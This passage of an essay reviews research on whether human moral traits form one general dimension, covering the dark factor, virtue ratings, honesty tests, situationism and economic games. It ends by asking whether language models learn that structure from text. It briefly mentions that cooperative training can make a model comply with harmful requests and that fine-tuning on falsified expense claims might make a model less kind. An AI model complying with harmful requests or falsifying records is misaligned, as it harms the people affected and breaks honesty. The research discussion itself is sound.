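Critics also complain that psychologists had already discovered this disposition and named its opposite, Honesty-Humility. This is one of six broad dimensions in the HEXACO model of personality, which researchers derived from the adjectives people use to describe each other. People who score high on it are sincere, fair, modest and not greedy. Those who score low flatter others to get favours, cheat when they can gain from it and think they deserve special privileges.

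The dispute began with the Dark Triad. In 2017, Muris and colleagues called the concept largely redundant. A year later, Hodson and colleagues reported that what its three traits have in common almost fully overlaps with low Honesty-Humility, with up to 90% shared variance. According to Volmer, Koch and Wolff (2019), critics see the overlap among the traits as the opposite of Honesty-Humility, while defenders see a dark core that is more than the sum of the three traits.

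Horsten and colleagues, including the three psychologists who proposed D, tested whether D is the same thing as low Honesty-Humility. Across four studies with more than 2,500 participants, the two shared about 66% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.81. The researchers argue that this is not enough to make them identical. Foot length and body weight, for example, correlate at 0.82 among men but are different measurements.

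Their longitudinal test is less convincing. They found that D in 2014 predicted a range of dark traits in 2018 better than low Honesty-Humility did. But the comparison strongly favored D, because they had calculated D from the same nine questionnaires they were trying to predict and had measured Honesty-Humility with ten items from a different questionnaire.

A fairer test used outcomes on which the two definitions disagree. Low Honesty-Humility helped predict pretentiousness even after the researchers accounted for D. D in turn helped predict distrustful beliefs and also a lack of empathy, which HEXACO assigns to another dimension, Emotionality. So the two measures are not interchangeable, though part of the difference follows from the questionnaires' content. For instance, one item for D is about feeling sorry when one upsets people.

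Agreeableness is easier to tell apart from D. In the HEXACO model, disagreeable people are ill-tempered, quarrelsome and vengeful. Disagreeableness correlates with D at 0.45, so the two share about 20% of their variance. A 2020 article in Horsten's (2023) dissertation concludes that agreeableness and the common core of dark traits are functionally different constructs. The critics' main argument is that researchers shouldn't posit more constructs than necessary.

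D also correlates at −0.32 with conscientiousness, another HEXACO dimension. If the HEXACO dimensions were independent, as the model treats them, the shares of variance they have in common with D would add up. In the original data, Honesty-Humility shared up to 64%, agreeableness 20% and conscientiousness 10%, for a total of up to 94%. The true total is probably lower, because scores on the three correlate somewhat in practice. Even so, D could be mostly a blend of three dispositions that can vary separately, in which case a scrupulously honest person who never forgives an insult would not be unusual.

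People who cheat, manipulate and feel entitled seem to differ from others along one broad dimension, whether psychologists call it the dark factor (D) or low Honesty-Humility. It is much less clear that bad temper and irresponsibility belong on the same dimension, and that question matters more for the unity of character than the choice of name.

### Questionnaires about virtue

If people vary along one dimension from good to bad, that dimension should also appear in studies of virtues. The largest dataset comes from a questionnaire about 24 "character strengths", such as kindness, honesty, creativity and bravery, which psychologists selected partly by reviewing historical lists of virtues. *Integrating psychological and cultural perspectives on virtue* (McGrath, 2014) analysed four samples totalling 1,070,549 people, nearly all of whom had answered questions about themselves online.

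All 24 strengths loaded positively on the first component, which McGrath called Good Character. Among the 634,933 Americans, it accounted for 41% of the variance. If the strengths were unrelated, it would have accounted for about 4%. By the formula from the first section, 41% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.38 between strengths.

This component may not measure morality. Its highest loadings were for leadership (0.77) and for zest, hope and gratitude (0.76 each), ahead of kindness (0.72) and honesty and fairness (0.71 each). Someone could be energetic and optimistic and still defraud people. McGrath notes that the component resembles the general factor of personality, which may also reflect social skill more than goodness.

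McGrath then added components one at a time. With two, Good Character split into Goodness (fairness, modesty, prudence, honesty) and Inquisitiveness (curiosity, creativity). With three, Goodness split into Caring and Self-Control. Kindness had a loading of 0.78 on Caring and 0.21 on Self-Control, while prudence had loadings of 0.17 and 0.81. Honesty loaded on both, at 0.40 and 0.63. The same three components appeared in all four samples. One sample was 713 homeowners in Oregon who answered a version with some negatively worded items, so the pattern does not come only from people agreeing with whatever they read.

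Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014), in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, focused more closely on morality. They asked 173 students and residents from the Winston-Salem area of North Carolina to rate themselves on 41 statements covering fairness, honesty, compassion, temperance, moral concern and general morality. They also asked 493 friends, relatives and colleagues to rate these participants.

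The six traits correlated at 0.45 on average in the self-ratings, and a single factor accounted for 57% of the variance. Two of the traits, general morality and moral concern, were broad by design, with items such as "Is a moral person", so they were bound to correlate with the rest. But the other four still correlated at 0.42 on average, so the general factor does not depend on those two. The exception is temperance, which correlated at only 0.17 with compassion. This fits McGrath's division between Self-Control and Caring.

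### Liking and self-flattery

The halo effect could partly explain all of these figures, whether people are rating a friend or rating themselves too favorably. It could also affect D, since people who want to look good will deny all of the dark traits.

McGrath considers whether people overstating their own virtues could explain his result, and thinks it cannot explain most of it. The people in his samples had sought out a long questionnaire and gained nothing by exaggerating. Earlier studies had also found that removing the first factor from self-ratings usually made them less accurate. But modesty was the strength least related to Good Character (0.37), which is also what one would expect if some people were boasting.

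Ratings by other people are a better test. In the study by Helzer and colleagues, people's ratings of their own overall moral character correlated at 0.36 with an informant's ratings, and two informants' ratings of the same person correlated at 0.24. If each informant's rating combines something both informants see with something only one of them sees, a correlation of 0.24 means that about a quarter of the variance in informants' ratings came from what both see.

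Agreement about overall character does not by itself show that the traits go together in the person. The sharper test is whether one person's rating of Tom's honesty predicts someone else's rating of his kindness. An impression that exists only in one rater's head cannot produce that. One can estimate these crossed correlations from the published averages, treating the traits as equally weighted and assuming that they correlate as strongly in informants' ratings as in self-ratings:

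**overall agreement = [a + (k − 1)x] / [1 + (k − 1)c]**

Here k is the number of traits, a is the average agreement on the same trait, c is the average correlation between two traits when one person rates both, and x is the crossed correlation. For self-ratings and informants, k = 6, a = 0.27, c = 0.45 and the overall agreement is 0.36, so x is about 0.18.

The drop from 0.45 to 0.18 suggests that much of the general factor exists only in the rater's opinion. But 0.18 is still two-thirds of 0.27, which suggests that most of what two people agree on about someone's honesty extends to that person's other virtues. This rough estimate points to a general factor that is real but considerably weaker than it appears in self-ratings.

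Two raters could also share a bias, if likeable people think well of themselves and have friends who think well of them too. Helzer and colleagues tested this by asking informants how much they liked the person. When the researchers controlled for liking, agreement between self and informant stayed at 0.36, and agreement between informants rose slightly, to 0.28. This is only partly reassuring, because participants nominated their own informants, and few people nominate someone who dislikes them.

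A larger worry is that the students' informants hardly agreed with each other (0.08), while informants for the other residents agreed more (0.36). Helzer and colleagues suggest that parents may have rated their children generously, or that young people's characters are less settled. Either way, the evidence that outside observers see the same general character comes mostly from 100 residents and the people who knew them.

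Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, separated these influences more carefully in two samples totaling 458 participants. They divided impressions of a person's character into what the person and the informants agreed on, what only the person believed and what only the informants believed, while controlling for positivity and a tendency to agree with statements. They found that impressions were largely idiosyncratic and strongly influenced by positivity. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*, in the first sample of 266 students the shared part accounted for less than a fifth of the overall impression and the person's private view for about a quarter.

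This seems to contradict Helzer and colleagues, who found that liking made almost no difference, but they tested its effect on agreement between raters, not on the general factor. A friend's goodwill can inflate the general factor by raising every rating he gives, without making him agree more with other raters. So although their controls show that liking does not create the agreement, it may still contribute to the 57%.

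The shared part is small, but it predicts things that private opinions do not. In the second sample, participants who considered themselves moral, and whose informants agreed, gave more money to a common fund and were more respected. By contrast, people who privately thought of themselves as especially moral were more likely to endorse various moral foundations. This is a reason for caution about studies in which people report both their values and their virtues, since the same favourable self-image can affect both answers.

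Pringle and colleagues also found that people with good shared reputations tended to be higher in honesty-humility, agreeableness and conscientiousness, the same three traits that people high in D tend to lack. Studies of virtue and of vice therefore seem to have found opposite ends of roughly the same dimension, even though the first started from fairness and kindness and the second from manipulation and spite.

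### Whether anyone can measure overall goodness

A factor that appears in everyone's ratings might not measure how good people are. The psychologist Jessie Sun, who also worked on the study with Pringle, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel examine this problem in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (2025). They argue that nobody is likely to build a "moralometer", an instrument that could accurately rank people by overall goodness.

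They distinguish between an overall quality that causes its parts and one that only summarises them. Their example of a summary is socioeconomic status, which combines income, education, wealth and occupational prestige. A pay rise increases a person's status but does not give her a degree. Overall goodness might work the same way, in which case kindness, honesty and loyalty could all contribute to it without correlating at all. The bookkeeper would become a worse person by cheating on receipts, because cheating is bad, but she might treat her junior staff no differently. D is supposed to be a disposition that causes the separate traits, which is a much stronger claim than that it summarises them.

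Calculating a summary of someone's moral character also requires deciding how much each trait counts. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether a stingy but fair person is better than a generous one who plays favourites, and doubt that there is always an answer. They think Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King, whatever virtues Stalin had, but that many closer comparisons have no exact answer.

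The choice of weights matters less if virtues are correlated. Sun and Schwitzgebel describe one judge who cares only about compassion and fairness, and another who gives equal weight to compassion, fairness, purity and respect for authority. If these four traits were unrelated across people, the two judges' overall scores would correlate at about 0.71, even if both observed everyone perfectly. If every pair of traits correlated at 0.45, as in the self-ratings that Helzer and colleagues collected, the scores would correlate at 0.90. With the weaker crossed correlation of 0.18, they would correlate at 0.81. A general factor would therefore make a moralometer more feasible, though the judges would still disagree about many individuals.

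The questionnaires may leave out something important. Most of them describe how people treat those around them, because that is what friends and relatives can see. Sun and Schwitzgebel contrast someone who is extremely kind to loved ones but never gives to charity with someone who is a jerk to everyone nearby but donates a tenth of his income and saves two lives a year. On some utilitarian views the second is the better person, but friends would probably rate the first much higher.

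## Whether good conduct in one area predicts good conduct in another

Researchers can test character more directly than by asking friends and relatives if they give the same people several chances to behave badly and record what they do. Psychologists did this with schoolchildren in the 1920s, and researchers now run similar tests in which adults divide real money. In both cases, people who behave well in one situation are only slightly more likely than others to behave well in the next. It is also unclear what behaving well means when a person has to choose between two good motives, such as loyalty to a friend and fairness to everyone else.

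### Hartshorne and May's honesty tests

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. In one test, the researchers secretly copied the children's written answers, handed the papers back for the children to mark, and then checked who had changed an answer. In another, children had to write inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so hard that a high score meant they had peeked. To test stealing, the researchers gave children a box of puzzles with a coin in it and checked whether the coin came back. They also ran tests at parties, in athletic contests and through work that children did at home.

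As reported earlier, the correlation between any two situations was only around 0.20. If half of the children cheat in each of two situations, a correlation of 0.20 means that 60% of those who cheat in the first also cheat in the second, compared with 40% of those who are honest in the first. Correlations tended to be lower when the situations were less alike.

Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of specific habits that children learn in particular situations. The psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed their data in 1963 and thought they had slightly overstated this. He found evidence of an underlying trait of honesty, but agreed that children do not divide into the honest and the dishonest.

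### The situationist argument

From the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used findings like these to argue that most people have no virtues or vices in the traditional sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), their target was "global" traits, which a person shows reliably both in repeated situations of the same kind and in very different situations that call for them. A temperate person, for example, shows restraint in restaurants, at home, with alcohol and in sexual matters. Harman and Doris accepted that people have "local" traits, such as temperance when eating at home, and that a few people might be thoroughly virtuous.

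They relied mainly on experiments about helping. In a 1972 study, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who found nothing, although this study had problems with replication. In a 1969 study, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with only 7% of those who were with a stranger who ignored the noise. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiments, an authority figure told participants to give an innocent person increasingly strong electric shocks. In one version, 65% continued to a level they believed was lethal.

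Harman and Doris were concerned more with what determined whether people helped than with how badly they behaved. A compassionate person would help someone whether or not they had just found a dime, and would respond to a scream even if a stranger ignored it.

Critics have questioned whether these results apply outside the laboratory. In 2019, Philpot and colleagues analysed 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the incidents, so victims usually got help. Most bystanders did not intervene, however. On average, there were about 16 bystanders per incident, and fewer than 4 of them intervened.

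Other critics accept the results but interpret them differently. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think fear of embarrassment explains much of this behaviour, which would mean people have stable dispositions, though not virtuous ones. Another reply is that Milgram's participants were compassionate but put obedience first. If so, their willingness to cooperate led them to do harm, much as training a language model to cooperate can make it comply with more harmful requests. Defenders of Aristotle add that he never expected most people to be virtuous.

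Using the helping experiments in this way also raises a statistical problem, because they show how much the average person's behaviour changes with the situation, not whether the same people tend to behave best in every situation. If a teacher sets a harder exam, the average mark might fall from 70 to 40 while the same pupils still come top. Likewise, a passive stranger could make everyone less likely to help without changing who is most likely to. To find out whether the ranking changes, researchers have to observe the same people in several situations, as Hartshorne and May did. Their correlation of 0.20 is therefore better evidence for Harman and Doris's view than Milgram's results are.

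### How weak correlations add up

A child's behaviour in a single test also depends on luck. He may be tired, not notice the chance to cheat, or already know the answers. These accidents tend to cancel out when researchers combine the results of many tests.

Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at 0.2, that each test has a variance of 1, and that a child's total is the sum of nine tests. The nine variances add up to 9, and the 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs add 72 × 0.2 = 14.4, so the variance of the total is 23.4. Suppose the same children then take nine more tests of the same kind. Each old test correlates at 0.2 with each new one, so the covariance between the two totals is 81 × 0.2 = 16.2, and their correlation is 16.2 / 23.4, or about 0.69.

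For k tests with an average correlation of r, the same steps give kr / [1 + (k − 1)r], the formula given earlier for Cronbach's alpha. Psychologists call it the Spearman–Brown formula when they use it to work out how reliable a longer test would be.

Reliability here is the expected correlation between the totals from two equally good sets of tests. The next table compares a total's reliability with how well that total predicts behaviour in a single new test.

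| Number of tests in the total (r = 0.2) | Correlation with another total of the same size | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The middle column supports the critics of situationism. Single tests can correlate weakly even when children really differ in their average honesty, and nine tests measure those differences fairly well. The last column supports Harman and Doris. Even after fifty tests, a child's total accounts for only about 19% of the variation in what children do next, and no number of tests could raise this above 20%. A firm hiring bookkeepers could benefit from knowing their average honesty, but that average would be a poor guide to whether a particular bookkeeper will falsify a particular receipt.

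The formula also doesn't explain why the tests correlate, since Thomson's overlapping elements would produce the same reliability as a single trait of honesty. And the total is only as broad as the tests in it. Nine tests of cheating at arithmetic might give a very reliable score that has little to do with stealing. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, note that researchers have to combine behaviour from dissimilar situations to predict how someone behaves in general.

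Newer studies have found much higher consistency. *Moral Character* describes one by Meindl and colleagues, who asked college students to report on their own honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days. Correlations between a student's behaviour at one point in the day and the same kind of behaviour later that day ranged from 0.35 to 0.74. Correlations between average behaviour in the first and second halves of the study ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. Bollich and colleagues avoided self-reports by having coders classify snippets of speech for signs of empathy, gratitude, blame and condescension, and found correlations above 0.47.

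These results refute the idea that circumstances alone determine moral behaviour, and *Moral Character* concludes that radical scepticism about character traits is not well supported. But a student's life usually changes little over nine days. If she is truthful with her friends and lies to her landlord in both halves of that period, she will appear perfectly consistent. The studies are therefore better evidence for stability, which Harman and Doris accept, than for consistency across different kinds of situation. They also compare each trait only with itself, so they don't show whether an honest student is also kind.

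### A cooperative phenotype

Economic games make it easier to compare different kinds of good behaviour, because the researcher can set the rules and everyone's choices involve real money. Three games are especially common:

- In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. On average, people give around 30%.
- In the trust game, one player can send money to another. The researcher multiplies it, usually by three, and the recipient decides how much to return.
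- In the public goods game, players can put money into a common fund, which the researcher increases and divides equally among them.

In 2014, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand had 576 people play all three games, taking both roles in the trust game, as well as games in which they could punish others. McAuliffe and colleagues report that generosity in each cooperation game loaded on one factor and punishment on another. Peysakhovich and colleagues concluded that people have a general and stable inclination to give something up to benefit others, which they named the cooperative phenotype. According to the Yale Daily News, people's choices were consistent when they played again an average of 124 days later.

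Peysakhovich and colleagues found that people who cooperated more in the games endorsed cooperative values more strongly, but did not find that they reported having cooperated more in the past. In all of the games, unlike in most of life, the players have done nothing to earn the money, don't know their partners and will probably never deal with them again. So a factor common to four such games could reflect a general willingness to help, or only how someone treats free money and strangers.

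McAuliffe and colleagues had 276 people, mostly students, make six decisions in the dictator game and six in each role of the trust game. They also asked people who knew the participants to describe how altruistic, trusting and trustworthy they were. A general factor in the game decisions was moderately related to these descriptions and to how participants described themselves, so the games seem to measure something visible in ordinary life.

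But when 200 of the participants returned at least a week later and played again, the general factor no longer significantly predicted either set of descriptions. Average giving in the dictator game was also lower, at 29% instead of 36%. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that the games measure different traits once people have experience with them. Perhaps people bring their everyday habits to an unfamiliar game and drop them once they have learned how it works. If so, behaviour in a well-practised task would be a poor guide to a person's character outside it.

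The correlations between behavior in different economic games are positive but small. In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Giving in the dictator game correlated with contributions to the public good at 0.22 in Norway, 0.31 in the United States, 0.12 in Sweden and 0.13 in Austria. In Norway, giving was almost unrelated to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (0.05). These correlations are close to those Hartshorne and May found for children's honesty ninety years earlier, even though the games are much more alike than the tasks Hartshorne and May compared, such as a written test and a box of puzzles.

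Reigstad and colleagues describe cooperation as remarkably stable over time. About four months after playing two games, Norwegians who had given nothing in them cooperated about 30% of the time on average, compared with roughly 50% for those who had given part of their money and 60% for those who had given all of it. People tended to keep their rank in cooperativeness, but those who had given nothing were still far from consistently selfish.

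### Several kinds of prosocial behaviour

Böckler, Tusche and Singer (2016), in *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, gave 329 people fourteen measures of prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others. These included economic games, questionnaires, donations to real charities, and a computer game in which participants raced through a maze for money and could use up their keys to unblock another player's path. A factor analysis sorted the measures into four groups.

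| Kind of prosociality | What people high in it did |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | Gave money to strangers, helped in the maze and donated to charity |
| Norm-based | Paid to punish players who shared too little |
| Strategic | Gave more when the other player could punish them, and helped less when helping was costly |
| Self-reported | Described themselves as helpful, empathic and unselfish |

People's scores on the four factors were uncorrelated. If the fourteen measures were unrelated, each would account for 7% of the variance. The altruistic factor accounted for 15%, so there is little sign of a single disposition behind them all. Self-descriptions were also a poor guide to behaviour. Women, for example, described themselves as more prosocial than men did but behaved less altruistically in the tasks.

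The case for exactly four kinds is weaker. Böckler and colleagues calculated strategic giving by subtracting what people gave in the dictator game from what they gave when the other player could punish them. People who gave generously in the dictator game would therefore tend to score low on strategic giving, whatever their motives. In a later correction to *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, Böckler and colleagues acknowledged that their test of the four factors had produced impossible values. They offered two repaired models, one that kept all four kinds and one that dropped the strategic kind.

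This study and the work on the cooperative phenotype mostly agree, though they appear to conflict. Both found that people who give to strangers in one task tend to do so in others, and that willingness to punish is largely separate. They differ in what they count as prosocial. A player who pays to punish a stranger for treating someone else unfairly is enforcing fairness, which many people would consider good. If we count such punishment as good conduct, the general factor nearly disappears.

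Giving and punishing may not be completely separate, though. Egloff, Richter and Schmukle, in *Need for conclusive evidence that positive and negative reciprocity are unrelated*, criticised an earlier study that reported no relation between returning favours and rejecting unfair offers, partly because of its sample size. The Norwegian data have a similar weakness, since the correlation between contributing to the public good and punishing rests on only 95 people, and a sample that small could easily miss a correlation of 0.2.

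People who make the same choice may do so for different reasons. Lugrin (2025) attributes prosocial behaviour to several motives that vary in influence with the context. If one person shares out of sympathy and another because everyone else does, the second will become less generous than the first when everyone else stops sharing.

### When good motives conflict

In the cases so far, the selfish option has usually been the wrong one, but real moral choices can also set one good motive against another. Suppose a colleague who is friends with the bookkeeper discovers what she has done with her receipts. Reporting her would be disloyal, but keeping quiet would be unfair to the firm and to everyone who earned their bonus honestly.

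When a man must choose between speaking up out of fairness and keeping quiet out of loyalty, a general disposition to treat people well might not help to predict his choice. Suppose his fairness and his loyalty are each the sum of a general concern for others and a part of their own. If his general concern is 6, his extra fairness is 1 and his extra loyalty is 3, then loyalty outweighs fairness by 9 to 7 and he keeps quiet. Raising his general concern to 8 makes him both fairer and more loyal, but he still keeps quiet, because loyalty now outweighs fairness by 11 to 9. General concern adds equally to both motives, so only the specific parts decide the outcome. This would change if general concern strengthened one motive more than the other, but a general factor could account for much of people's everyday conduct and still predict very little about such conflicts.

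Dungan and Young, in *Understanding the adaptive functions of morality from a cognitive psychological perspective*, proposed that whistleblowing depends on how much someone values fairness over loyalty. They tested the idea with Adam Waytz in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness-Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013). People who recalled reporting wrongdoing tended to explain their decision in terms of fairness, while those who recalled keeping quiet wrote more about loyalty. These explanations could partly reflect hindsight, since people usually find a respectable reason for what they have already done. In other experiments, participants wrote in favour of either fairness or loyalty before deciding whether to report someone. Those who wrote about fairness were more willing to report.

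The writing task gives better evidence that the balance between fairness and loyalty affects the decision. It also suggests that this balance depends partly on circumstance, since a short piece of writing is unlikely to change anyone's character. But most of these cases were low-stakes or imagined, and an employee who might lose her job has other things to weigh besides these two motives.

People also seem to want different virtues in different roles. When Dungan, Waytz and Young described a loyal person and a fair person, participants preferred the loyal one as a friend but considered fairness the greater moral virtue. This makes the character ratings in the previous section harder to interpret, because they came largely from friends and relatives, who benefit most from a person's loyalty and may hardly notice unfairness to strangers.

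Loyalty to a group can have the same effect on a larger scale. Dungan and Young report that people judged a harmful act more harshly when a member of another group committed it than when one of their own did, although for impure acts they were harsher on their own group. An experiment by Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv, published in 2008, suggests that love of one's own group and hostility to outsiders are different dispositions. They divided people into rival groups and let each person give money to one of two pools. Both pools helped the giver's own group, but one also took money from the rivals. People gave almost exclusively to the harmless pool.

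So people can be generous to their group without wanting to hurt anyone else. Outside the laboratory, though, they may have no way to help their group without harming others. If the only way to protect a village is to attack its neighbours, the villagers most willing to make sacrifices for each other may also do the most damage.

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai make the much stronger claim in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the people who commit it think it is right or even required of them. They argue that people use violence to create, protect or restore the relationships they think they ought to have. For example, a father beats a disobedient son to uphold his authority, and a man kills his brother's murderer because he believes he owes it to his family. Fiske and Rai use "moral" descriptively, for what the violent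 person considers good, and do not defend the violence.

Fiske and Rai's evidence comes largely from histories, ethnographies and the accounts of violent people, so it is hard to check how much violence fits their theory. Violent people have good reason to present themselves as righteous, and a person high in D would have a justification ready, since such beliefs are part of D's definition. One way to tell moral motives from self-serving justifications is to ask who benefits. A robber gains from believing that his victims deserved it, whereas a man who avenges his brother may expect to die for it. Even if Fiske and Rai are wrong about most violence, the clear cases are enough to show that strong moral motivation does not guarantee good conduct.

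### Three meanings of general goodness

A person can be good in some respects and bad in others. A gang member might share his money with his friends, visit them in prison and be willing to risk his life for any of them, but rob shopkeepers without hesitation. An inquisitor might never lie or take bribes, and treat rich and poor alike, but have heretics tortured until they recant because he believes they will otherwise suffer in hell and take others with them. Whether either man is good "in general" depends on which of at least three meanings we give the phrase.

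General goodness could be **strong concern for others**, which is roughly the opposite of D and is what the cooperative phenotype is supposed to measure. The gang member has a great deal of concern, but only for a few people. The inquisitor could care deeply about everyone, including the people he tortures, and his concern for their souls may be part of why he tortures them.

It could also be **balance among motives**, so that no single motive overrides the others. The gang member clearly lacks this, as his loyalty overrides any sense of fairness to shopkeepers. More devotion to his friends would not make him better. The inquisitor is a harder case because he may feel pity, value fairness and respect authority in reasonable proportion, and still conclude that an hour of torture is better than eternal damnation.

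The inquisitor lacks practical wisdom, which Aristotle regarded as the ability to deliberate well about how to live. A wise person would see that the act is terrible and the doctrine behind it uncertain, and would stop. The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar defends Aristotle against Harman and Doris by arguing that people whose conduct looks erratic to outsiders may be acting consistently with their own values and plans. This is a fair point about how to interpret experiments, but such consistency is not enough for practical wisdom, because the inquisitor has it too.

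Concern for others, balance among motives, and practical wisdom would also look different in data. Differences in how much people care about others would make kindness, honesty and generosity rise and fall together, which produces a general factor. Differences in balance would not, because two people with the same total score can have it distributed very differently. To measure balance, researchers would have to compare a person's scores with one another or watch what she does when her motives conflict. Practical wisdom is the hardest to measure, since someone has to decide what the wise choice would have been. Most general factors that psychologists report are therefore evidence about concern for others, or about a reputation for it, and much less about balance or wisdom.

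### The unity of the virtues

Some ancient philosophers thought that anyone who truly has one virtue must have them all. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that the virtues are a single kind of knowledge. Aristotle treated them as distinct but thought that each requires practical wisdom, and that anyone with practical wisdom has all of them.

Generosity illustrates his argument. A generous person has to know how much to give, to whom and when. If she gives away money that she owes to someone else, that is unjust, and Aristotelians would not count it as true generosity, so she must understand justice to be reliably generous. She may also need courage, if a powerful person would rather she kept her money. The same reasoning applies to each virtue, so full possession of any one requires the others.

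On this view, the gang member's loyalty and the inquisitor's honesty are not really virtues, because wisdom does not guide them. This protects the thesis from counterexamples but makes it nearly useless for prediction. A child who is honest in tests but steals coins does not count as having the virtue of honesty. The thesis describes people with perfect virtue, and Aristotle thought there were few of them. It is compatible with any correlation between honesty and kindness among the partly honest and fairly kind people whom psychologists study.

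Modern philosophers have proposed weaker versions that are more informative about ordinary people. Gary Watson, in *Virtues in Excess* (1984), considers the claim that someone with one virtue must have at least some sensitivity to the concerns of the others. A generous woman might not be especially just, but she would need to care at least somewhat about whose money she is giving away. Susan Wolf, in *Moral Psychology and the Unity of the Virtues* (2007), argues that the virtues share a body of knowledge about what matters, but that a person can have this knowledge without always being disposed to act on it. The bookkeeper could then be kind and brave, understand why moving receipts is wrong, and still move them.

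Neera Badhwar goes further in *The Limited Unity of Virtue* (1996), arguing that the virtues are united within a domain of life, such as work or friendship, but not across all domains. Her view comes closest to a claim that psychologists could test. Hartshorne and May's correlations give it some indirect support, because they were weaker when the situations were less alike, but they were only between tests of honesty. A direct test would check whether people's honesty at work predicts their kindness at work better than it predicts their honesty at home, as Badhwar's view implies.

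## The argument from human moral structure to language models

No language model has ancestors who had to feed infants or catch cheats, so natural selection cannot have given it separate mechanisms for care and fairness. If a model's moral traits are organised like a person's, the likeliest source is the text that people write. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Human moral dispositions have a certain structure, meaning that some traits tend to go together.
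2. Human text reflects that structure.
3. A model that learns to predict the text also learns the structure.
4. Fine-tuning moves the model's own behaviour along it.

If all four are true, training a model to falsify expense claims should make it less kind to the extent that dishonest people tend to be unkind.

Critics of premise 1 can object that psychologists disagree about what the structure is. Ratings of character suggest a general factor, but people's behaviour is much less consistent, and moral concerns cluster differently across countries. A defender could reply that the argument works for any structure, since a model could learn weak correlations as well as strong ones. This answers the objection, but it also means that the argument alone gives no reason to expect one axis instead of several.

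### Three things that text records

Premise 2 is more doubtful, because text is a poor record of how people behave. An embezzler's emails seldom mention the embezzling. Human writing contains at least three kinds of moral information:

- how authors behave in the text itself, for example when they insult someone on a forum or patiently answer a stranger's question
- how they describe and judge people, in novels, obituaries, court reports and gossip
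- the moral theories they state, in sermons, philosophy papers and articles about moral foundations

Only the behaviour of authors directly reflects the dispositions in premise 1. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests how a model could learn these dispositions. It defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring a persona can make the speaker's text easier to predict. If people who are rude on forums also lie more often, a model that has just processed a rude sentence will predict better by giving more probability to a lie. But the model can learn only correlations that appear in writing, and few documents show how the same author treats both an employer and a child.

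Moral theories described in a model's training text could mislead researchers. A model might sort moral questions neatly into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity because it was trained on articles about Moral Foundations Theory, even if those categories don't determine its conduct.

### Heroes and villains

A language model could learn a single good-versus-bad axis from descriptions of people even if humans have several separate moral motives. Suppose honesty and kindness are unrelated in real people, but writers fill their stories with equal numbers of heroes and villains. Each trait appears in 90% of heroes and 10% of villains, and the two traits are independent within each group. The share of characters who are both honest and kind is then 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41%, compared with 25% if the traits were unrelated across all characters. The correlation between the traits is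 (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.64, and all of it comes from how writers build characters.

Descriptions of real people may have a similar bias, because of the halo effect. For fiction, we can check how strongly traits go together. The Open Source Psychometrics Project, a website, has collected volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on hundreds of traits. *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026) reports that six dimensions account for 74.6% of the variance in these ratings. The three largest appear in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026):

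| Dimension | One end | Other end | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool to Hero | Weak, incompetent, lazy, stupid | Powerful, capable, purposeful, intelligent | 24.4% |
| Angel to Demon | Safe, pure, virtuous, humble | Dangerous, depraved, corrupt, arrogant | 20.4% |
| Traditionalist to Adventurer | Serious, predictable, humorless | Playful, unpredictable, funny | 14.6% |

Purity and humility are at the same end of one dimension here, although Haidt traces purity to avoiding disease and Curry traces humility to settling conflicts. Bundling like this could turn several human motives into one moral axis. But that axis does not describe all of character. *Ousiometrics* (2021) points out that the hero and demon directions are at right angles, not opposite, so a capable character can be either good or wicked.

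### Whether a model learns the pattern

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, tested premise 3 with the same character ratings. They calculated the correlation between every pair of 385 traits across the characters. Then they had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, respond to everyday situations as someone at each end of a trait, such as joyful and miserable. They used the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases as the direction for that trait.

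The relations among the model's directions closely matched those in the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was still 0.71 without comparisons between near-synonyms. The prompts named well-known characters, which could have raised the correlation, but on a subset of 220 traits it was still 0.64 without the names, compared with 0.78 with them.

Two components dominated the model's trait directions. One explained 37% of the variance and separated knowledgeable, precise people from ignorant, vague ones. The other explained 22% and separated warm, kind, forgiving people from cold, cruel, vengeful ones. This is good evidence that the model learned how people describe characters, but it isn't evidence that the model learned how traits go together in real people, because the human ratings were themselves descriptions of invented people.

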